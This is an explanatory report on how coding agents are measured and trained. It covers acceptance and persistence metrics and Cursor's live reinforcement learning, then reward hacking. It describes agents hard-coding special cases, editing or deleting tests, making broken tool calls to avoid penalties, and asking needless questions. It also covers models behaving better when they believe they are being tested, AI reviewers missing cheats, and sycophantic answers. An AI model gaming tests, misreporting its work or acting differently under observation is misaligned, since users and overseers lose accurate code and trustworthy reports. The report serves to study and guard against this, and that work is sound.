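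Holdout tests work for agents too, but detecting rare disasters requires very large ones. Suppose again that removing approval prompts raises the chance of a destroyed database from one in 100,000 sessions to one in 10,000. With 10,000 sessions in each group, the vendor should expect about one loss without prompts and 0.1 with them, too few to tell the groups apart. The time saved would be obvious within days. With 100,000 sessions in each group, the expected losses are ten and one, and the difference would usually be clear. A large vendor can run that many sessions, but it would also have to find out about losses that appear months later or fall on people who aren't its customers.

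## Reading acceptance rates for coding agents

A holdout test large enough to detect rare disasters takes time, so companies that sell coding agents mostly rely on quicker signs that programmers like the work, four of which are common.

| Metric | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Share of suggestions that programmers keep when they appear | Whether the code works, or lasts more than a minute |
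| Edit persistence | Share of the agent's changes still in the code after a set time | Flaws nobody has noticed, and damage outside the code |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | Share of replies in which the user complains or reports a failure | Users who fix the code themselves or leave without a word |
| Merged changes | Share of proposed changes that a project's maintainers add to the shared code | Reviewers' time, work that nobody proposed, and later problems |

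All four depend on judgment calls about what users' behavior means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's autocomplete training. The system records a rejection if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within 10 seconds, even if they are still thinking about the suggestion.

Cursor uses a language model to read users' replies and find signs of dissatisfaction. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz write that moving on to the next feature is a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error message is a reliable sign of failure. But users may also move on because they haven't noticed a problem. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents, but they also couldn't detect problems that developers didn't mention.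 About 90% of the breakdowns they found required extra effort or reduced trust rather than causing irreversible damage, which suggests that complaints mostly measure annoyance.

Merge rates are also misleading, because they leave out conversations that never produce a change to review. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. Cursor reports that about a third of one-message conversations with its cloud agents lead to a pull request, and that 67% of those merge. When the user sends 12 or more messages, over four in five conversations lead to a pull request, but only 59% of those merge. Despite the lower merge rate, at least 47% of these longer conversations end in merged code, compared with about 22% of the one-message conversations.

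A merge also doesn't show how much work the review took. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that after they adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Someone other than the programmer who chose the agent may be doing that extra work.

### Why acceptance became the standard measure

Acceptance rate became popular when AI coding tools were mainly autocomplete. GitHub's Copilot suggested the next few lines, and the programmer either accepted them or kept typing. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) surveyed Copilot users about their productivity and matched 2,047 responses to their usage records. They compared acceptance rate with many other measures, including whether accepted code was still unchanged at intervals from 30 seconds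 to 10 minutes.

Acceptance rate was the best predictor of perceived productivity. Persistence of accepted code was a weaker predictor, and it grew weaker over longer periods. The researchers suggest that after a while people stop thinking of the code as Copilot's, so they don't credit or blame Copilot for what happens to it.

This result was convenient for vendors because acceptance is also the easiest of these signals to collect. But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate explained about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. Ziegler and colleagues recommended using acceptance rate for coarse monitoring and warned that finer questions needed other methods.

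GitHub optimized the original Copilot for the highest acceptance rate possible. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. The company began to optimize for other measures too, including how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning then produced overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary commentary.

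### Feeling faster and being faster

GitHub compared acceptance rate with how productive people felt, so its result is only as useful as those feelings are accurate. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested how accurate such feelings are (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

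Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why they felt faster even though they were slower. If so, they weren't necessarily wrong to prefer the tool, but their satisfaction was a poor measure of their speed.

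The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an unreliable guide to the current effect. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten programmers from the original study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

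METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

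More recently, in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The result doesn't show how using either model compares with working alone, but it makes a slowdown from current tools seem much less likely.

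It is less clear whether people have become better at judging the benefit. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. As far as METR knows, that trial is the only study to have compared people's estimates with measurements of their own work, so the evidence for a large gap comes from 16 programmers using tools that are now obsolete. Still, a vendor shouldn't assume that users judge their own productivity accurately.

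### How much agent code survives

To count as persistent, code must at least be kept after the programmer's first impression of it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured persistence in sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. In the first data release, in April 2026, about 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits, the saved versions of a project. By September it was 59%, across almost 18,000 sessions. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects had also more than tripled, so the two figures describe different groups of people.

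Most of the lost code was code the programmer decided not to commit. Both figures are probably too high, because the data exclude sessions in which the programmer abandoned everything the agent produced.

A high survival rate can also mean that nobody is checking the code. Baumann and colleagues defined "vibe coding" as sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. In those sessions, 65% of the agent's code survived, compared with 56% when the programmer and the agent wrote the code together. But a security scanner found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for jointly written commits.

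People may vibe code different kinds of projects, so this doesn't prove that a lack of checking caused the flaws. But a vendor looking only at persistence would have concluded that the less secure code was better. The vendor couldn't have corrected this mistake by looking at complaints, because users in Claude Code sessions pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts whichever way they worked.

### How Cursor trains on live reactions

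A vendor that only monitors these metrics can later correct a misreading. Cursor also trains on them, so training can build the metrics' flaws into the model.

It began with Tab, its autocomplete tool, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

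0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor released a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours and collected reactions to it for the next round of training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. Most of the benefit came from showing people fewer suggestions they didn't want.

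Cursor then applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users.
2. Its software records how they respond.
3. Cursor converts those responses into rewards.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model using those rewards.
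5. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse in some unexpected way.
6. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

Live training avoids a weakness of simulations, which can imitate a programmer's computer much more easily than they can imitate the programmer. Its speed also keeps the data recent. If Cursor trained the model on reactions to a much older version, the training would be more likely to keep strengthening a behavior that had stopped being useful.

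In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish the underlying rates, but if 60% of edits had persisted before, a 2.28% relative gain would have raised that to about 61.4%. This gain is modest, though a company that can release several versions a day may be able to accumulate many like it. The first two measures closely resemble the user reactions that Cursor trains on, so they are better evidence that the training worked as designed than that programmers ended up with better software.

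### Broken tool calls and too many questions

Cursor has publicly described two ways the reward went wrong. The first involved invalid tool calls, such as requests the software couldn't carry out. Cursor originally discarded these examples, so an agent that made a broken call avoided the negative reward it would have received for attempting a hard task and failing. Training therefore taught Composer to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

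Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a discarded example effectively scores 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an attempt has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, so the agent does better by making a broken call, which gets the example discarded. The same is true whenever the agent is more likely to fail than succeed. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

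The other, subtler flaw was that part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor did want it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never made asking more questions worse than editing. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward until that share stabilized.

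This second failure made the agent too hesitant, whereas most worries about customer preferences concern agents that are too bold. A bad metric can cause either problem, and a safety team could easily mistake hesitancy for progress, because an agent that asks more questions looks more careful. But Composer was asking because questions carried no penalty, and unnecessary questions can teach people to stop reading them.

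Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works well for autocomplete because the programmer can keep typing when no suggestion appears. When an agent does nothing, the task remains undone and the user has to answer a question or start again. The same scoring rule can therefore be harmful for an agent, so a vendor can't safely copy it from autocomplete.

### Whether real users prevent cheating

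Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because every step from collecting data to calculating the reward may contain a flaw to exploit. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done, and when they object to a cheat, they in effect alert developers to the flaw behind it.

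Feedback from real users does reveal some failures. If an agent says it has fixed a button that still doesn't work, the user will probably notice within minutes and complain. Simulated tests also can't anticipate everything a real programmer will try.

The argument is weaker when the user can't see the problem or doesn't mind it. Someone who just wants a test to pass may be pleased with an agent that weakens it, and ChatGPT users gave a thumbs up to flattery. Cursor says it caught the excess questions through monitoring, not complaints. Both of Composer's failures happened because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Cursor also argues that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want, which is true by definition but doesn't cover these failures.

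User feedback can also come too early to reflect flaws in the code. Cursor says that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a security flaw comes to light after a month, Cursor would already have trained on the original user's reaction as a success and could have released more than 140 newer versions.

A harmful action can also barely change the average, even when feedback is prompt. Cursor notes in its description of Composer 2.5 that one error among hundreds of tool calls has little effect on the final reward. To address this, Cursor adds a written hint at the step that went wrong, sees how the hint changes a "teacher" model's choices, and trains the agent toward those choices for that step only. Cursor used this method for problems such as calls to tools that don't exist. It might also work for an action that exposes a password, but someone would have to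 find that action first.

### Choosing a metric

A vendor should start by pairing an immediate signal with a delayed one. Dissatisfied follow-ups arrive within minutes and can reveal a bad release the same day. Code persistence after a month, bugs traced to the agent's changes and security scan results take longer to arrive, but they can show whether the immediate signal was right. The vendor should also keep at least one delayed measure out of the reward, because once it trains on a measure, an improvement in that measure is no longer independent evidence that the agent has got better.

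The next step is to work out what the reward omits. One way is to list how a session can end, including when the agent asks a question, a tool call fails, the user closes the window, or the log is incomplete. The vendor can then compare the score for each ending with the score for trying the task and failing. If an ending scores better than a failed attempt, the agent may learn to use it to avoid failing. Endings whose data is discarded deserve particular suspicion. The vendor can also imagine two sessions that produce the same working code, one of which exposes a customer's data. If both get the same score, training on that score won't discourage the leak.

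Even a careful list will miss things, so the vendor also has to watch what the agent does. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model started, during training, to write long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. Cursor monitored training for new behaviors like these and added further rewards when necessary. Heule and Katz describe alerts for Cursor's live product that go off when a tool's error rate rises well above normal. Cursor calculates the normal rate separately for each tool and model, since some models make certain mistakes more often.

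Similar alerts could track how often the agent edits files, asks questions or touches anything outside the project. They should go off for falls as well as rises, and someone should read a sample of the sessions before deciding whether the change is good. Each new version should also be compared with a fixed older version, not just the previous one. If each version made 1% fewer edits than the last, no single update would look alarming, but after 100 updates the agent would be making 63% fewer edits. At one update every five hours, that would take about three weeks.

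## Judging code by whether it passes the tests

Tests seem to avoid the problems with user reactions. A test runs the code and usually returns a result within seconds, and that result doesn't depend on the programmer's mood. Developers therefore use tests heavily in reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts a task, software runs the tests, and the agent gets a reward if its code passes. Customers also treat passing tests as evidence that the job is finished, especially if they can't read the code or don't have time to.

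Test results are used both to train the agent and to judge its code. If training teaches an agent to pass tests without solving the problem, its results will still look good to the customer.

### A fix that leaves the bug in place

Suppose a program has a function that should report whether a number is prime. It wrongly treats every odd number above 1 as prime, so a test that expects 9 not to be prime fails. The programmer asks an agent to fix the failing test, and the agent adds two lines:

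```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n == 9:          # added
        return False    # added
    return n == 2 or (n > 1 and n % 2 == 1)
```

The test now passes, but the function still returns the wrong answer for 15, 21 and 25. A careful reader would notice that the number 9 appears in both the test and the fix, that nothing about primes makes 9 a special case, and that the faulty last line hasn't changed. Running the function on 15 would reveal the error in seconds. A real fix would check whether any smaller number greater than 1 divides n.

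The agent could instead have edited the test to expect 9 to be prime. That is easier to spot, since fixing a bug rarely changes the right answer. But tests are sometimes wrong or out of date, so an edited test is a reason to look closer rather than proof of cheating.

### How often agents cheat on tests

Counting such shortcuts is hard because an honest pass and a dishonest one get the same score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by making an honest pass impossible. It altered the tests in two benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models, to contradict the task descriptions. The "one-off" version changed a single expected answer, for example by requiring code to classify 7 as not prime. The "conflicting" version added a second copy of a test with a different answer, so the same input had to produce two different results.

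They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the rules. For the tasks from large software projects, they also threw out any task where the original human fix or the unchanged program passed.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from large projects, but on 2.9% of those from a set of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests or wrote special cases for them. Others redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted how many times the tests had called a function and changed the function's output based on the count. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model known for special-casing tests, cheated more than later Claude models.

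Instructions made a large difference on the short problems. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 only to follow the description and not modify the tests, it cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting tasks. Telling it to stop and explain any flawed test, and not to shape the code around the tests, cut the rate to 1%, but a user who types "fix the failing tests" gives no such instruction. On large projects, the stricter wording helped much less, reducing the rate from about 66% to 54%.

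These rates apply only when an agent can't pass the tests honestly. If one real task in 50 were like this, and an agent cheated on half of those, it would cheat in this way on one task in 100. The overall cheating rate could be higher, because agents may also cheat on tasks that are possible but too hard for them. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting large-project tasks from 33% to 38%.

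Newer Claude models cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of a separate set of impossible coding problems and Mythos Preview on 37.5%. With a prompt discouraging cheating, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes early results from a Goodhart Labs benchmark that gives agents tempting shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%. The benchmarks use different tasks, so these figures don't form a single trend.

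The figure for Fable 5.2 may also be too low. In one environment where it did cheat, peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These tests took only a couple of days and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it believes it is being tested. If so, it could cheat more when working for customers than it does on benchmarks.

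Anthropic has found signs of the same thing in Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the company's audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

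### Recovering deleted code during training

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two examples of an agent finding shortcuts during training. To create harder practice problems, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional. Composer then had to rebuild the feature, and the feature's tests determined the reward.

In one task, Composer found a cache left by a Python type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data. It worked out the cache's format and recovered the deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's inputs. In another task, it found compiled Java files and decompiled them into readable code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. Cursor discovered both workarounds with agent-based monitoring tools.

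A customer who had accidentally lost a function might be delighted if an agent recovered it from a cache. Here it counts as reward hacking because Cursor wanted Composer to practice writing the feature, and rewarding it for searching for leftover traces of it strengthens a different skill. The finished code may have been good, so the tests and a user's reaction would not necessarily have revealed the problem, and someone had to look at how the agent produced it.

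### Whether customers tolerate shortcuts

To tolerate a shortcut, a customer has to see it and accept it. Most of the evidence is about whether anyone looks.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with an AI agent with those that people wrote alone in the same open-source projects. Among merged pull requests, 79% of the AI-assisted ones had no recorded review or comment from anyone else in the project, compared with 19.8% of the others. Newcomers using AI got the least scrutiny, although projects usually give newcomers the most. Maintainers merged their changes after an average of 0.18 days (about four hours), compared with 3.7 days for newcomers working alone.

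Gao and colleagues suspect that people were using AI for easier tasks, but didn't test this. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so the missing comments are good evidence of less discussion but weaker evidence of less reading.

By contrast, only 1.3% of the changes that agents submitted under their own accounts closed without any comment or review, and maintainers merged just 55.3%. A person's name on the change may reassure maintainers enough that they skip the discussion. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) studied 40,214 pull requests by people and agents in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, and likewise found that the submitter's characteristics influenced whether a change was merged more than anything else did.

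Even a recorded review may not involve much human judgment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. People often steered the agent rather than evaluating the code themselves.

When people do engage, though, they seem more demanding. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. This fits Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer after companies adopted agents, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers have simply lowered their standards.

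People also decide how closely to check a change. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how much time they had and the possible consequences of its actions. That can be sensible, but a shortcut that passes the tests is likely to increase trust in the agent until someone discovers the shortcut.

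Two studies that Salerno and colleagues review suggest why people might miss it. In an eye-tracking experiment, developers looked longer at code labeled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, and their behavior didn't match their stated intentions. In the other study, students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. People who don't understand a function are less able to question why it treats the number 9 differently.

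Customers do object when a shortcut is obvious. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer whose agent "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. Complaints like this may have contributed to the lower cheating rates of later Claude models, but the rates alone can't establish that. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, predicts that easily noticed failures will improve fairly quickly because they get in the way of commercial uses. It is more skeptical that hard-to-measure failures will improve. It reports that cheating was common on very difficult tasks and that the agents often didn't mention it.

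Customers probably overlook shortcuts more often than they knowingly accept them. But the evidence is thin, because none of these studies showed customers a shortcut, explained it and asked whether they still wanted the code. Some surely would, since hard-coding an answer can be fine in a throwaway demo, though it is much less acceptable in software that calculates doses.

### What stricter measures find

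Companies choosing an agent often compare benchmark scores, most of which also count passed tests. The best known came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. OpenAI, which helped create it in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

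OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests were too strict. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Flaws like this make agents look worse than they are. But every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problems from memory, so a rising score could mean that a model had been trained on more of the answers.

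OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Low coverage was the most common verdict among the engineers reviewing each task for 9.4% of all tasks, while a separate AI-assisted review put the share at 4.1%. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

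Even a fair test may not reflect what a project needs. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-generated changes as if deciding whether to merge them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, and The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also had them judge human-written changes and adjusted for how often they rejected those. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may well have changed since.

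FrontierCode tries to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for what they would merge. A solution with any "blocker", a problem that would stop a maintainer from merging it, scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for meeting the weighted criteria, which also cover things like style and readability.

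In one task, agents had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move, a flaw the maintainer had said must be fixed before the code could be accepted.

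Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October. It has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and it puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. The change separated models that had looked similar:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
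| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |

A buyer looking at the older scores might have chosen Kimi K3 over Opus 5.5 to save money, expecting to lose about 10 points. The gap is almost 28 points on the stricter version.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026. No solution can score above 100%, so if all tasks count equally, at least 49.1% of attempts cleared every blocker. Up to about half may still have contained something a maintainer would refuse to merge. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't easily check the grading. *FrontierCode 1.1*, by the research group Epoch AI, labels that earlier version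 of the benchmark "Not enough info".

Maintainers' approval doesn't guarantee that code is secure either, so buyers may need to measure security separately. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities. The model passed the functional tests on 59.8% of the tasks but the security tests on only 19%.

### Checks for a buyer or reviewer

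A buyer can't spend 40 hours writing criteria for every change, but some useful checks cost very little.

| Check | What it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some tests hidden from the agent | Special cases and other code written to fit the visible tests | Someone has to write the tests and keep them secret |
| Lock the test files, or inspect every edit to them | Deleted or weakened tests | A few minutes, plus delays when a test really needs updating |
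| Run the agent's new tests on the old code | New tests that pass even with the bug present | A little computing time |
| Limit which files the agent may change | Edits unrelated to the task | Setting the limits, and raising them for larger jobs |
| Have a second model look for named shortcuts | Some of the subtler cheats | Model fees and time spent on false alarms |
| Have someone who knows the project review it | Partial fixes and code that will be hard to maintain | Skilled time on every change reviewed |

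Hidden tests are the most direct remedy. If the agent can see the test for 9 but not the one for 15, the special case fails. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they couldn't use the tests to find their mistakes. A buyer can avoid most of that loss by showing the agent some tests and hiding others. The hidden tests should cover different inputs, and the buyer shouldn't keep reporting their results to the agent, or it can fit its code to them too.

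Locking the test files takes less work. It would have stopped most of the cheating by Claude models on the conflicting tasks from large projects, where more than 79% of their cheats involved editing tests. It would have done less against GPT-5 and o3, which used a wider range of methods. Running new tests on the old code takes even less work and requires no judgment, because a test for a bug should fail while the bug is there. Lu and colleagues built this check into FrontierCode.

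A second model that reviews the code can miss much of the cheating. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors detected 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large projects, which are closer to the work companies buy agents for. Redwood Research found that AI reviewers missed much more when they weren't told which kind of cheating to look for, and that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them anyway. The reviewer should therefore get a list of specific shortcuts to look for and check the code itself rather than the agent's account of it.

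Buyers can also let agents end a task by flagging it for human intervention instead of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting large-project tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but the option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowers the success rate on ordinary tasks and interrupts the work whenever an agent gives up. A buyer who penalizes every unfinished task would discourage agents from using it.

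Human review costs the most. At $90 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $30. If one change in 100 contains a serious shortcut and reviewers catch half of them, a company spends $6,000 on reviews for each shortcut caught, so review pays for itself only if a missed shortcut would cost more than that. Reviewers will also find other problems, so the real threshold is lower. A company could reasonably require a full review for code that handles payments or personal data, and review a random sample of everything else. It could also use the sample to estimate how often the agent takes shortcuts on the company's own code, which no public benchmark can measure.

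## Whether people prefer confident answers to accurate ones

A customer who doesn't read the code has to rely on the agent's description of it, much as someone who asks a chatbot an unfamiliar question has to rely on the answer. If people rate confident wording more highly than accuracy, training on their ratings will teach a model to sound sure. Experiments on questions and advice show that people dislike refusals and hedges and like being agreed with, which is similar to preferring confidence but not the same.

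### False answers and refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 responses from an AI system to general questions on subjects such as health and law. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct and a false answer to each question. For each question, participants saw one of these answers or a refusal.

One group saw no refusals, so half of the answers it saw were correct and half were false. Two groups saw two refusals among the 18 responses, and another two saw four. In each pair, one group got refusals without an explanation, while the other was told that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

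| Response | Satisfaction (1–5) | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| False answer | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 in 18 | 1.9 | Not asked |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 in 18 | 1.4 | Not asked |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 | Not asked |

A false answer scored about 1.8 points higher than a refusal without a reason, more than twice the gap between a correct answer and a false one. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when refusals were rare. When there were four refusals, the gain was 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

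This doesn't mean people prefer answers they know to be wrong. Many probably thought a false answer might well be right, since people rated the accuracy of false answers just above the middle of the scale. They also gave their ratings immediately, before a false answer could do them any harm.

These scores can mislead a vendor. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. At 3.8 points for a correct answer and 3.0 for a false one, its average rating is 3.72. If it instead refused the ten questions it got wrong, with an explanation each time, those responses would score 1.9 points each and its average would fall to 3.61. A vendor comparing average ratings would keep the version that guesses, even though the other version gives the same correct answers and no false ones.

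A different survey question might have led the vendor to a different decision. At the end of the session, participants rated the system overall on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and these ratings didn't differ detectably between the groups. People can evidently dislike a refusal without thinking less of the system. But participants didn't judge the system's other answers to be any more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

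Nahar and colleagues also measured people's need for closure, or desire for definite answers and discomfort with uncertainty. They expected people with a high need for closure to dislike refusals more, but the gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was about 1.9 points whatever a person's score. People with a high need for closure did rate the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They were also somewhat worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so a system that always answers may be most likely to mislead the customers who like it most.

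### Answers that take the user's side

People also give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or was thinking of doing. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, chosen because the community had decided that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The models tested were from GPT-4o's generation, so the rates may differ for current models.

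The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who received a response that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior in a personal conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written scenario. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat.

People the model agreed with rated its responses 9–15% higher in quality, reported about 6–9% more trust in it, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the live chats, they were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends, so some of the harm falls on the person who doesn't get an apology.

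These experiments measured a preference for agreement, not confidence. The researchers didn't vary how sure the model sounded, and a model can disagree confidently. They also didn't include a neutral response for comparison, because readers often took neutral responses as approval. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. Participants only said they would return, so the experiments don't show how many would have.

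### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

In standard training on human preferences, raters see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts how much raters would like it. That score is the reward in reinforcement learning.

The most common kind of reward model assumes that the probability of raters preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

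P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters compare a confident and a hedged version of the same answer and choose the confident one 55% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score it higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed what happens next. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × score) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β represents how hard the training pushes toward high scores. In the example, training multiplies the odds of the confident version by (0.55/0.45)^β. If the model originally used both versions equally often, the results are:

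| Strength of training (β) | Share of answers in the confident version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
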